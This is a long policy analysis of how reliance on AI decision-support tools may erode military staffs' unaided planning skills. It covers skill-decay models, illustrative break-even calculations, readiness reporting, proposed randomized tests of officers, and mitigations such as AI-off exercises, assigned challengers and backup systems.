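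In the model's second period, a single employer has no future to protect, so it stops employing anyone who is worse than the AI. A commander who will hand over the brigade in two years has a similar incentive, because the next commander will have to deal with any lost skill. The army has no such end date, so it can't safely let each commander decide whether to depend on AI.

Two assumptions behind Singh and colleagues' formula fit armed forces badly. The first is that people practise working alone only when the tool really fails, whereas an army can also turn it off in an exercise. If the formula includes some learning that doesn't depend on failures, which Singh and colleagues allow for in their checks, the engagement needed to keep skill steady stays below 100 percent even for a tool that never fails. The second is that the employer knows how often the AI will fail and that nobody makes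 it fail on purpose. An enemy may attack the network at the worst moment, which makes skill more valuable than the average failure rate suggests.

### How early gains can turn into losses

Singh and colleagues assume the employer chooses how much people rely on AI, but in practice reliance often grows by itself. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who hands more tasks to an AI whenever it outperforms them, and fewer when it does worse. In the model, the person's skill grows with unaided practice and fades with delegation.

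A gap in performance therefore widens over time. Suppose an intelligence officer's assessments are slightly worse than the software's. The officer delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, which makes delegating look even wiser. An officer who is slightly better than the software delegates less and improves. The model has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and one with no skill and complete delegation. Huang and Vishnoi use the term path dependence for the way small differences at the start can determine which outcome an officer reaches.

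Their formulas roughly locate the tipping point. In their standard example, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with the same skill eventually loses all of it if they delegate more than a third of the tasks, and eventually becomes an expert if they delegate less. If the AI and the person both have a skill of 0.8, the person becomes dependent after delegating more than about 11 percent of the tasks. A better AI is more tempting to use, so more people become dependent on it. If people can also learn by reading the AI's work, they keep some skill in the end, but they can still become dependent.

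Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI and uses it in this way will eventually perform worse than if they had never had it. The person performs better at first, and this advantage lasts longer when the AI is better. But without the AI, the same person would have kept improving and eventually surpassed it.

That result depends on the model's generous assumption that unaided practice with feedback eventually brings everyone to a perfect 1. Many commanders get little practice at big decisions and little feedback on them, so they may stop improving well below that. If a commander's judgment would never have risen above 0.60 and the AI performs at 0.85, delegating every decision does not leave performance below what the commander would have reached unaided, at least while the AI works; the proof does not cover outages. The result is therefore more worrying for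 skills that people can master through repetition, such as reading imagery, than for judging an enemy's intentions.

A military can also keep reliance from drifting by fixing the share of tasks that officers delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi fix this share in their model, the tipping point disappears and skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With their standard rate of forgetting, skill ends at about 0.33 if a person delegates half the tasks and 0.67 if the person delegates a fifth. Nobody knows the real rate for staff work, so these figures can't be used to set how much officers should delegate. The results still suggest that a fixed rule protects weaker officers better than letting each one delegate whenever the software seems better.

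### Why going back is expensive

Supporters of dependence might argue that a force can always return to its old methods if AI disappoints. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) examines when a whole population would do so. In its model, people work with or without AI and tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, from 0 to 1, while AI-assisted work has the same value for everyone.

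Experts with a skill of 1 take up AI only when it is worth more than 1. If skills never faded, they would drop it as soon as its value fell below 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, the first people to try working alone do badly, so colleagues have little reason to copy them. With Lambiotte's usual settings, people don't go back to working alone until the value of AI falls below about 0.32, so everyone can keep using AI that is much worse than the experts used to be.

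The return point depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot. If relearning is twice as fast, they go back when the value of AI falls below 0.49. For an army, this suggests that good instructors and realistic exercises may matter more for recovery than slowing the original loss of skill. The speed of forgetting matters earlier, because it determines how quickly a population becomes trapped.

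Lambiotte simulates AI becoming much better for a time and then returning to its old value. In one set of simulations, populations nearly always recovered if the advantage was short but stayed dependent if it lasted more than about 16 time units, or roughly four months if people reconsider their methods every week. This resembles a targeting tool that works very well until the enemy learns to deceive it, by which time the staff may be unable to work without the tool.

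Recovery also depends on who still has the skill. In one of Lambiotte's settings, skill held by people working without AI did about three times as much to help the population recover as the same amount held by AI users. A few officers who still plan by hand may therefore help recovery more than the same expertise spread among colleagues who no longer use it.

Armies are less free and more organised than the population in Lambiotte's model. The people in the model are identical, meet at random, copy one another and don't look ahead, and Lambiotte has not fitted it to data. A general can order everyone to stop using a tool, and an enemy can force them to stop without warning, but neither would bring back their skills. People in the model are trapped because they choose not to go back to working without the tool, whereas soldiers in a war might have to go back at once, before anyone has had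 time to relearn.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a headquarters has an effectiveness of 0.60 without AI and 0.85 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the tool fails after people's skills have faded, effectiveness drops to 0.35. Let *f* be the share of time the tool is down.

A headquarters that never adopts AI always scores 0.60. One that depends on it has an average of

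0.85(1 − *f*) + 0.35*f* = 0.85 − 0.50*f*

This is more than 0.60 as long as 0.50*f* is less than 0.25, so *f* must be below 0.50. Dependence therefore beats never adopting AI unless the tool is down at least half the time. This result strongly favours dependence, and it would hold even with quite large changes to the numbers.

Now suppose the headquarters uses AI but also trains without it. The training takes time, which costs 0.02 of aided performance, and it holds unaided performance at 0.58. The average is then

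0.83(1 − *f*) + 0.58*f* = 0.83 − 0.25*f*

Training is worthwhile when 0.83 − 0.25*f* is greater than 0.85 − 0.50*f*, which means *f* must be more than 0.08. In a week of fighting, 8 percent is about 13 hours. If every hour matters equally, a headquarters that expects less disruption than that should accept dependence.

They probably don't matter equally, because the enemy chooses when to attack the network. Suppose decisions during outages matter five times as much as others. Training gains 0.58 − 0.35 = 0.23 during an outage and loses 0.02 the rest of the time, so it pays when

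5 × 0.23*f* > 0.02(1 − *f*)

This simplifies to 1.17*f* > 0.02, so the threshold falls to about 1.7 percent, or just under three hours a week. One failure a week as long as Starlink's in July 2025 would almost justify the training. Under the same weighting, depending on AI is better than never adopting it only if the tool is down less than a sixth of the time, whereas before the limit was half.

The threshold for training changes a good deal with the other inputs:

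| Change to the example | Training pays if the tool is down more than | The same, if outage decisions matter five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1.7% |
| Training costs 0.05 instead of 0.02 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Skills fade by only a fifth, to 0.48 | 17% | 3.8% |
| Commanders were weak to begin with: 0.40 unaided, 0.38 with training, 0.35 after fading | 40% | 12% |
| Too few staff for manual work: 0.20 with training, 0.12 without | 20% | 4.8% |

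The row on weak commanders gives the strongest version of the argument that Probasco and colleagues attribute to the PLA. If commanders' unaided judgment was already poor, a force loses little by letting it fade. But an army that has never tested its commanders' judgment can only guess whether it was poor.

The last row describes a headquarters that has cut its staff because AI saves labour. Training becomes less worthwhile and outages become far more harmful, because too few people remain to do all the work without AI, however skilled they are. A commander who looked only at the value of training might wrongly conclude that the cuts had reduced the problem.

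The calculation also assumes that *f* is fixed, though an enemy would have more reason to attack a network whose loss does more damage. Suppose an enemy disables a well-trained headquarters' tools 5 percent of the time but, with twice the effort, disables a dependent one's 10 percent of the time. With all hours weighted equally, the trained headquarters averages about 0.82 and the dependent one 0.80. If both lost their tools 5 percent of the time, the dependent one would average slightly more. Part of the benefit of training might therefore be that it gives the enemy a reason to attack something else.

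Silent failures would lower the thresholds too. The example assigns no value to skill while the tool is running, but skilled officers also catch some of the tool's mistakes. Averages can also hide a decisive failure, since a headquarters could have a good average after performing well for six days and losing the war on the seventh.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a real headquarters over years of AI use. The closest measurements to the 0.60 and the 0.85 are the scores from the Air Force's sprints, which cover operators and software on a few narrow problems. The assumed fall from 0.60 to 0.35 is about 40 percent, twice the proportional fall among the Polish endoscopists, and other colonoscopy studies found no clear fall. No study reports what regular training without AI would require of a staff or how much ability it would preserve. Peacetime records will understate the share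 of time that tools would be down in a major war, because that share depends on the enemy. The factor of five is a guess at how well the enemy would choose when to act.

Some of these numbers will stay unknown until there is a war. But an army could get a first estimate of the 0.35 for one brigade staff by switching off the staff's software for a day and giving them a hard problem.

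## How would a military know the ability was fading?

Armed forces check their readiness constantly, but these checks can reveal a decline in performance without AI only if somebody has measured that performance. American commanders, for example, report regularly on whether their units could carry out their missions, and senior leaders use the reports to plan operations and allocate resources.

### What the US Army reports now

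The central document is the unit status report, which covers people, equipment and training. The U.S. Army describes it as "a commander's report" that combines objective and subjective measures. A unit reports how much of its required equipment it has and how much of that equipment works. The training rating depends more on opinion. An earlier edition of the Army regulation based it on the commander's assessment of how well the unit performs its mission-essential tasks and an estimate of how many more days of training it needs.

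A *mission-essential task* is something the whole unit must be able to do, such as conduct an attack. The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021) allows three ratings for such a task. A unit is "trained" if it performs the task without significant shortcomings, "practiced" if it has the basics but may need a lot more training, and "untrained" if it can't do the task. Staffs at battalion level and above also choose their own tasks to support the unit's main ones.

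An outline for each task sets out the conditions, steps and standard. Observers mark the unit against it, but the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) calls the outline a starting point and repeats the rule that only commanders assess training. In an example from the manual, a fictional Captain Hawkins has rated her company as practiced at occupying an assembly area. She raises the rating to trained after a field exercise, having considered her platoon leaders' feedback, the outlines that evaluators from another company filled in, and what she saw herself.

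No public document appears to make any rating depend on whether a staff can plan or assess without its AI tools. The closest provision is the manual's instruction that units practise their most important tasks under harder conditions, including degraded communications and the loss of key leaders. But the manual classes this as "task mastery" rather than a rating, so a unit can count as trained without ever doing it. The outline for a particular staff task may include some practice on a poor network, and a commander can order the software turned off at any time. The omission is not surprising, because the manual and the current reporting rules, the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022), both predate the arrival of language models in American headquarters.

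### How a fully trained staff could be losing its skill

Suppose a brigade staff needs 70 points out of 100 to count as trained at planning an attack. The scores below are invented.

| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with AI | 80 | 90 |
| Score without AI | 72 | 45 |
| Rating | Trained | Trained |

The evaluators see only the top row, so they report an improvement. The manual's principle of "train as you fight" encourages the staff to train with its software, because it expects to have that software in a war. The report also rates equipment and training separately, although the training rating now depends on the equipment. If the software failed, the brigade could report the fault and still describe its staff as trained.

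Outside evaluators would miss the decline if they only watched the staff work with its software running. The manual requires external evaluations, in which leaders from outside the unit's chain of command judge its performance. These leaders can correct a commander who thinks too highly of the unit, but their report would not show how well the staff could work without the software.

The Army has lost planning skill before, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) describes a "significant loss" of units' ability to plan in detail, which deployed units and trainers had noticed over the previous decade. In Iraq and Afghanistan, staffs had begun planning with storyboards, which left out information their commanders needed. The warning was based on watching staffs at work and included no scores, so it is hard to say how much ability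 the Army had lost or has since recovered. If a staff plans badly without AI in 2027, the cause may be this earlier loss rather than reliance on AI.

Exercises with the network down come closest to testing unaided performance. The Marine Corps Association's *Enemy's Most Dangerous Course of Action* describes several in which simulated cyberattacks slowed decisions and stopped some staff sections from coordinating. Each unit eventually coped by finding other ways to communicate and switching to manual procedures it had prepared. A useful test would have to measure how long this took.

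### Why asking officers is not enough

Asking officers whether they could still manage alone would be easier, but a small survey shows that their answers would be hard to interpret. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) questioned students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Daily AI use in the sample rose from 52 to 96 percent. The share who felt able to check answers to difficult problems rose from 85.7 to 91.4 percent, then fell to 68.1 percent. The share who felt able to solve such problems themselves fell from 90 to about 73 percent.

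The survey measured respondents' confidence in checking but did not test whether they could do it. They may have lost skill, or they may have become more realistic about skill they never had. The sample also changed between waves, from 21 people to 36 to 23, and the share of students rose from 43 to 61 percent. The survey had no comparison group. About 18 of 21 people reported confidence in checking in the first wave and about 15 of 22 in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

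Another result from the same survey is a better reason to distrust self-assessment. On the hardest of the four mathematics problems, 93.8 percent of respondents in the last wave were confident in their answer, but only 47.8 percent of answers were correct. The size of the gap is uncertain because the percentages fit 15 people out of 16 and 11 out of 23, so seven people may have answered without saying how confident they were. Even if all seven were wrong, at least four of the 15 confident people would also have been wrong.

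Officers have stronger reasons than students to sound confident, because a poor rating reflects badly on the commander who submits it. The U.S. Army tells commanders that their reports must "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies", which suggests that it knows about the temptation to hide problems. Commanders also can't infer unaided skill from good results with the software on. In the logic-puzzle experiment, results with AI help overestimated how well people would do alone.

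### A workable test

A better method is to test officers repeatedly with the software off. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from other causes by randomly assigning staff officers to three groups for 18 months.

A normal-use group would work with AI as its headquarters usually does. A practice group would do the same but plan without AI one day a month. A low-use group would do most of its work by hand. Everyone would solve a planning problem unaided at the start and after 6, 12 and 18 months.

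If the normal-use group fell behind the low-use group, AI would be the likely cause, because assignment to the groups was random. If the practice group kept up, a day of practice a month would be enough to protect the skill for at least 18 months. If all three groups declined equally, the cause would be something else, perhaps jobs that involve little planning. Lieutenants would probably improve in all three groups, so never-skilling would appear as slower improvement in the normal-use group.

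The problems would have to be equally difficult, or an easy one at 12 months could hide a decline. Researchers could write four and vary the order, so that a quarter of each group gets each problem first. Officers talk to one another, so the maps, names and numbers would have to change between sittings. The assessors must not know which group an officer is in, because someone who expects AI to weaken officers may grade the normal-use group more harshly. The researchers should also put every plan into the same format, since officers who have read chatbot prose for a year may have picked up its style, which could reveal their group.

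The low-use group would be the hardest to maintain. Marine commands already have to provide Maven accounts to authorised staff, and few generals would withhold a useful tool from a unit that might go to war. A force that introduces a new tool in stages could use the last units to receive it as the low-use group, if it chose the order at random. Some officers in that group would use chatbots anyway, so researchers would need records of actual use. The four unaided tests would also give officers four days of practice, which might hide part of any decline. Testing some extra officers only at the end would show how much the practice affected the results.

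### What to score

Assessors could start by giving officers a planning problem and timing how long each one takes to produce a usable plan. Officers could score well on time alone by being careless, so the problem should also contain planted errors, such as a route that sends tanks over a bridge too weak to hold them or a schedule that has trucks driving at 90 miles an hour. Assessors would count how many of these errors each officer finds and how many correct facts the officer wrongly challenges.

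The quality of the options is harder to grade, but parts of the work have fairly clear answers. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists 18 steps in mission analysis, including identifying constraints and separating facts from assumptions, and assessors could compare an officer's work on these steps with an agreed list. Two assessors should independently judge whether each course of action would work and whether the courses of action really differ. If the assessors often disagree, their grades are unreliable.

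The last thing to score is *calibration*, which is whether an officer's confidence matches his or her accuracy. An officer could give a probability for each of ten statements about the scenario, such as "the enemy's reserve is north of the river", whose truth its writers have already decided. One who is 90 percent sure of all ten but right about six is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers can turn such answers into a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. This officer's score is

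(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

Lower scores are better. Someone who said 60 percent every time would score 0.24, and someone who admitted to having no idea by saying 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The overconfident officer therefore did worse than both. Such officers would be especially dangerous in an outage, when a commander has little to go on besides the officers' stated confidence.

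Examiners could also have officers retake the test with the software on and some of its answers deliberately wrong. Scoring it the same way would test how well officers handle software that fails without warning.

### How many officers the test would need

The number depends on how small a loss the researchers want to detect. They usually express effect size, *d*, as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, *d* = 0.5 means a difference of five points. At *d* = 0.5, the average officer in the weaker group would score below about 69 percent of the stronger group.

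Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent *power*, meaning that if the effect is real and of the expected size, four out of five such studies would detect it. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, a good approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

An exact calculation gives these figures:

| Effect | *d* | Officers per group | Officers in three groups |
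|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 394 | 1,182 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 64 | 192 |
| Large | 0.8 | 26 | 78 |

A test of individual officers is therefore feasible. The Army's Command and General Staff College alone teaches about a thousand officers a year, although researchers would have to follow them into their next jobs. If a quarter of participants dropped out, a study that needed 192 officers would have to start with 256. It would need fewer if researchers adjusted for each officer's starting score. With a correlation of 0.7 between starting and final scores, about 33 officers per group would be enough to detect a medium effect, instead of 64.

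A study of 192 officers would take a modest amount of time. If each officer took four one-day tests, the testing would take 768 officer-days. If two assessors each spent an hour on every plan, the grading would take 1,536 hours, which is less than one person's working year. But a study of this size could miss a small loss of ability, which would take more than a thousand officers to detect.

### Why whole headquarters are harder to test

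Commanders ultimately need to know how well a headquarters works as a team. A team produces one plan, however many officers contribute to it, so a study would count each headquarters once. Detecting a medium effect would take 64 headquarters in each of three groups, or 192 in all. Even a large effect would take 78 in all, more than the roughly 60 combat brigades the US Army has had in recent years, including those of the National Guard.

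Researchers could test each officer in a headquarters separately, but the results would not be fully independent, because the officers share a commander and learn habits from one another. If each staff has 20 officers and a fifth of the variation in scores comes from differences between headquarters, the researchers would need 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many officers as they would if the results were independent. Detecting a medium effect would then take about 307 officers per group, or 16 headquarters, and 48 headquarters for all three groups. Individual tests would also not measure what a staff gains or loses by arguing over a plan.

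Time is another obstacle. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned includes six training tables for brigade staffs, and any test would have to fit around such training. Officers also change jobs often, so many of the people in a headquarters might be different after 18 months. A lower score could then mean that the staff had lost skill, or only that its best planner had left.

Temporary teams would be a reasonable compromise. Detecting a large effect between two groups would take 52 teams of five officers, or 260 people. A staff college could assemble them, but five students who met last month are not much like a brigade staff that has worked together for a year.

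Simulation could make each test more informative. A computer could run the same plan 100 times against an opponent that varies its response, which would reduce the effect of luck. If one plan worked in 70 runs and another in 40, the first would probably be better, at least in the conditions the simulation covers. Software could also play the enemy and the subordinate units, so a brigade could be tested without hundreds of soldiers in the field. However, a staff that does well in a simulation may only have learned how to score well in it. And testing one headquarters on five problems gives a more accurate score for that headquarters, but doesn't increase the number of headquarters sampled.

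A brigade commander who only wants to know about one staff needs much less evidence. Suppose the staff planned a river crossing without software in nine hours in 2027, and a similarly experienced staff couldn't finish a comparable plan without software in 24 hours in 2029. The commander would have good reason to worry because the brigade would be unready for an outage, although the comparison wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

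## What can a military do to keep the ability?

If a brigade staff does badly with its software off, its commander first has to choose which abilities are worth keeping, because practising everything the staff once did by hand would use up all the time the tools save. The commander can then train people to keep those abilities, or ask for systems that fail less often so that people need the abilities less. So far the Pentagon seems to have done more about its systems than about the training.

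### Choosing what to keep

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) describes drawing a "competence line". Leaders would sort the US Army's tasks into those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should share, and those that soldiers must be able to do without a machine. The Army would then train and assess people accordingly. A staff could still routinely use AI for tasks in the last group, as long as it could also do them without AI.

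For a brigade staff, the result might look like this. The allocation is an illustration and does not come from Reid.

| Group | Brigade tasks | What the staff practises without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Merging data feeds, formatting orders, adding up fuel and ammunition | Spotting an impossible total or a unit in the wrong place |
| Shared | Searching drone video, matching weapons to targets, drafting courses of action | Small samples of each task |
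| Soldiers alone if necessary | Keeping track of the battle, judging what the enemy will do, making one workable plan, weighing the risk to civilians | The whole task, against the clock |

Software should merge the feeds, since no staff could combine dozens of them by hand. In an outage, officers need to keep a rough picture of the battle by updating a paper map from radio reports. That is a separate skill, and someone who has spent years watching symbols move on a screen may not have it.

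A small staff could never do most of the shared work in full without software, but it can practise picking the few targets that matter most. An imagery analyst could search an hour of drone video by eye each month to stay able to spot the detection software's mistakes. The bottom row lists tasks that a brigade would need to do within hours of losing its tools, before anyone could relearn them.

A military can choose which skills to keep by what a staff needs when its network is down, because those needs change much more slowly than AI's weaknesses. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, which cites experiments at the Army War College, language models may not yet be suited to the art of military planning, as opposed to the science. If a military kept only the skills that AI lacks, software would calculate the travel times to a river and people would choose where to cross. That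 division would have to change whenever a better model came out.

Reid wants commanders to identify what their soldiers must be able to do without AI. Commanders know their units' missions best but move on after a few years, so an army could set a short list of unaided tasks for every brigade and let commanders add to it. Choosing the tasks takes only some staff time. No army appears to have adopted Reid's scheme, and nobody has tested whether it would change what soldiers can do.

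### Exercises with the tools off

The most direct way to train is to switch the software off and give the staff a problem. Armed forces already do something similar for navigation. In *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, Delaporte (2026) points out that militaries kept teaching the map and compass after they came to rely on GPS, and argues that they should also learn to work both with and without AI. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* that the US Army is again stressing such basic skills because it may lose GPS and radio in a future war. The advice predates military chatbots. In Losey's *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (2023), Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the military should assume its communications would fail in places.

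Map reading is easier to practise than command, because soldiers who misread a map soon discover they are lost, while a staff that misjudges the enemy may never find out. An exercise without AI would therefore need to end with someone telling the staff what the enemy had been doing and which of their guesses were right.

Research on skill decay supports regular practice, but almost none of it comes from military headquarters, and the evidence from headquarters is only observational. Marine units in exercises coped with simulated cyberattacks by switching to manual procedures they had prepared. An infantry officer writes in Small Wars Journal that at the Army's training centres, units whose junior leaders are used to making decisions recover quickly from setbacks, while centralised units struggle. The article is not about AI, but an outage would force junior leaders to make more decisions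 themselves.

The main drawback of practice without AI is the time it takes. If a staff of 20 planned without AI for one day a month, it would spend 240 officer-days a year on this, about the same as leaving one post empty. In the staff college trial of mission analysis, AI reduced the work from about 70 hours to four. If a real staff saved as much, using AI for two or three mission analyses a month would free enough time for the practice day. In many headquarters, the day could also replace training that the staff would do anyway.

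Some exercises that cut off the software should come without warning, because staffs that know the date of an outage will print what they need the night before. The outages should also vary in length, since a staff that copes for an hour may be exhausted after two days. Other exercises should leave the software on but feed it false data. An article from the Modern War Institute compares AI with the M16 rifle, which jammed in firefights and lost soldiers' trust, and argues that leaders need training in what to do when a system fails.

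It is hard to say how many forces practise working without AI. The US Army instructs units in its training manual to practise with poor communications, which often leaves them with less software. The captains whose brigade used AI to write its orders in Louisiana advised others to rehearse without it.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Staffs could also get some practice while using the tools. A captain planning a river crossing would mark a site on the map and write down where the enemy's reserve probably is before the software showed its own suggestions. The captain would still get the AI's help, but would also have made a guess that could turn out wrong, which is how people learn to judge.

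Some inconclusive evidence suggests that it matters whether people answer before or after consulting AI. The West Point cadets, who had to answer before getting a machine's advice, resisted bad advice better than the civilians who could ask a chatbot first. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who spent more of their time working alone also improved more.

A targeting cell could not spare the time for officers to judge every case before seeing the software's answer. If ten officers had six minutes to check each of 1,000 recommendations a day, spending three of those minutes on an independent judgment would halve their checking time. If the software hid its answer in only one case out of 20, the cell would make 50 independent judgments a day, which would take two and a half hours in total. Each officer would practise five times a day. The headquarters would also build a record of how often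 its officers and software disagreed, and which was right.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the software's may defend their own too stubbornly. The cadets ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. A tired officer could also type in anything just to see the software's answer, so someone would need to check the entries occasionally.

No armed force appears to have built this delay into its software. The brigade in Louisiana had such a delay by habit, because its planners worked out each course of action at the map before the AI drafted an order.

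### Unaided work before access

An army could require new officers to show that they can do a task alone before it gives them the AI tool for that task. This would mainly guard against never-skilling. A lieutenant might have to write three sound intelligence assessments by hand before getting an account on the software that drafts them.

Augier and Porchia's *AI in Military Education* applies to officers a medical paper's warning that people who use AI can lose skills ("deskilling"), never learn them ("never-skilling") or have the wrong behaviour reinforced ("mis-skilling"). Officers who first learned planning through a model that ignored supply limits, for example, might come to think that plans need not account for them. Augier and Porchia still want AI in the classroom because they think that using it well can reduce these risks. To use AI while limiting the risks, students could solve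 a problem on paper in the morning and repeat it with AI in the afternoon, when they would know enough to see where the software had gone wrong.

Civilian evidence suggests that delaying access matters more for some AI tools than for others. School students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, but trainee endoscopists who learned with software that marks growths seem to have done well. Although none of these studies tested soldiers, it seems reasonable to let new analysts use detection software early but delay their access to tools that write the whole assessment.

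Adding a week of unaided work to the course at a staff college with 1,000 students a year would take up about 20 officer-years annually. Students would also reach their units slightly later or learn less of something else. Civilian ship's officers had to learn celestial navigation for their licences, which is a precedent for requiring unaided skill. With AI, however, the pressure is to use the tool. The Marine Corps orders its commands to provide Maven accounts at every echelon, and no force is publicly known to require an unaided test before granting access.

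Courses about AI are much more common. The Pentagon's 2020 education strategy lists six kinds of learner, from those who lead AI projects to those who use the products, and Japan's armed forces have stressed AI literacy. A course on how models go wrong may help an officer doubt a bad recommendation, but the officer would still need to know how to come up with a better one.

### Assigned challengers

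A headquarters can give somebody the job of disagreeing. Britain has done more of this than most countries. After the Iraq war inquiry criticised flawed intelligence and groupthink, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018, *The Good Operation*, which encourages everyone involved in planning to challenge assumptions. In 2022 it set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which tests assumptions with wargames, outside experts and *red teams*, groups that argue against a plan or play the enemy. Both were meant to improve decisions in general, but they could also help against automation bias. In a brigade, one officer could study the reports given to the software before seeing its conclusion, then make the best case for a different one.

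The evidence for red teams is mostly historical and rather mixed. In 1976 the American government asked a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's view of Soviet military power. The CIA revised its estimates, but many of Team B's own claims later proved exaggerated. Commanders may also ignore a red team that is right. The Israeli analyst who warned about Hamas was already doing a red team's job, and a senior officer dismissed the warning. A red team therefore needs someone senior who wants to hear bad news. It is easy to ignore if it works in an obscure office, but it may start to think like the planners if it sits too close to them.

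A full-time challenger would take up one post in a staff of 20. If the job rotated every week, each officer would do it for two or three weeks a year, so the officers would share both the practice and the unpopularity that comes with the job. The job maintains their skills only if the challenger works without AI. An officer who asks a second chatbot to criticise the first may find more errors, but gets little practice at spotting them unaided.

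Software can also criticise people's work. An American intelligence research agency has been developing a system that reads an analyst's draft report, points out evidence the analyst overlooked and comments on the reasoning. Analysts who write the first draft themselves might keep more of their skill than analysts who only correct a model's draft.

### Using AI to provide more practice

AI can also supply the practice it takes away. To rehearse realistically, a staff needs a headquarters above it, neighbouring units and an enemy, and filling these roles normally takes a lot of people. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes an exercise in which a language model filled some of them. For two weeks, 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, which had to cross a river.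 A single medical service officer with little experience of targeting staffed the cell that represented the corps above them.

The faculty gave the model Army manuals, the corps's orders, the division's own plans and intelligence summaries from earlier years. It then produced daily updates on three divisions, damage reports and reports on the enemy. When the faculty put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind schedule, the model generated two new intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units. It also generated a fictional mass migration that caused unrest behind the division's lines. By the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead.

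In this arrangement the AI did the work of people outside the staff, so the students still had to make plans, unlike a staff whose software drafts the plan. Weist says a battalion could run such a game at its home base without waiting for a real headquarters to be free. If a staff that now gets two serious exercises a year could hold one a month, it would complete 60 exercises rather than 10 over five years. By Klein's account of expertise, that much variety could build judgment if the staff learned after each game what it had done wrong.

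Weist does not report whether the students planned better afterwards, with or without AI, and no comparison class did the same exercise under a human headquarters. The results mostly concern output. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. Real headquarters also send too much paper, so this may be good preparation, but a student with 20 pages to read has a strong reason to ask a chatbot for a summary.

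The article warns that the model can invent plausible damage reports, that language models in wargames tend to escalate, and that relying on them could produce shallow work and weaken judgment. AI allowed the medical officer to run the exercise without being an expert, but a non-expert would have trouble noticing if the AI's advice on targeting was wrong, and the students could have learned the mistake. Experienced instructors would have to check the scenario.

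Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, propose using AI to play an enemy that adapts during a wargame. They argue that this would make young officers more confident and adaptable, and they call for clear doctrine, instructor training and continuing evaluation. Confidence is a doubtful aim on its own, since officers could gain it by learning to beat one model. Changing the model between games, or having a person take over as the enemy without telling anyone, would make it harder for officers to rely on one model's habits.

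### Backups that keep the software running

Armed forces can also try to make outages rarer and shorter. Military planners often prepare four ways of doing something, which they call primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A brigade's primary method might be Maven over a satellite link, its alternate a smaller model on computers inside the headquarters, its contingency a digital map without AI, and its emergency method paper and radio. Only the last two require officers to make the assessment themselves.

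A headquarters that runs a model locally can keep using it when jamming cuts its connections or a distant data centre is damaged. Delaporte cites Ukraine, where the Delta system and its AI modules identify thousands of Russian targets a week despite jamming and damaged infrastructure. The model still needs electricity, so the headquarters has to carry batteries or generators. It also needs fresh data, which may have stopped arriving. Like a remote model, a local one can give wrong answers with no sign that they are wrong.

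Buying from several suppliers helps if one withdraws or its product fails. In May 2026, after the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not add enough people or facilities to evaluate them all.

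Having several models helps less when they all depend on the same network. Suppose each model is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the network is down 2 percent of the time. A headquarters with one model would be without AI about 3 percent of the time, and a headquarters with eight would still be without it about 2 percent of the time. The models may also share the software that connects them to military data. Delaporte argues that the models are largely interchangeable and that real control lies with whoever runs this software. Many American headquarters use Maven for this, and if it failed, they would lose every model inside it. Changing models also takes work, as the removal of Claude showed.

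Local models and extra suppliers make outages shorter and rarer, but they don't preserve the staff's skill at working without AI. They may even speed up its loss, because staff have fewer outages to practice in. Backups are still worth having, since a working tool serves a commander better than a staff struggling with paper. But a force that invests in them would need to schedule more practice to compensate.

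Keeping older systems in use can preserve skill because people have to do more of the work on them. A staff that plans on its old digital map once a month keeps some skill as well as a spare system. If the map goes unused, the staff may forget how to log in and operate it. Keeping old software costs money for licences, repairs and security updates, which is partly why organisations replace it. The Pentagon is moving away from keeping older systems and has already replaced several with Maven.

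### What the rules require

No American rule appears to require a headquarters to maintain its ability to make decisions without AI. The main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They name deskilling as a risk to readiness and want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software and train operators, commanders and technical staff in how it fails. Even these changes would not require anyone to practise making decisions without AI. Requiring a human to approve each strike would not preserve the skill either, because someone who could not have chosen the target alone can still approve it.

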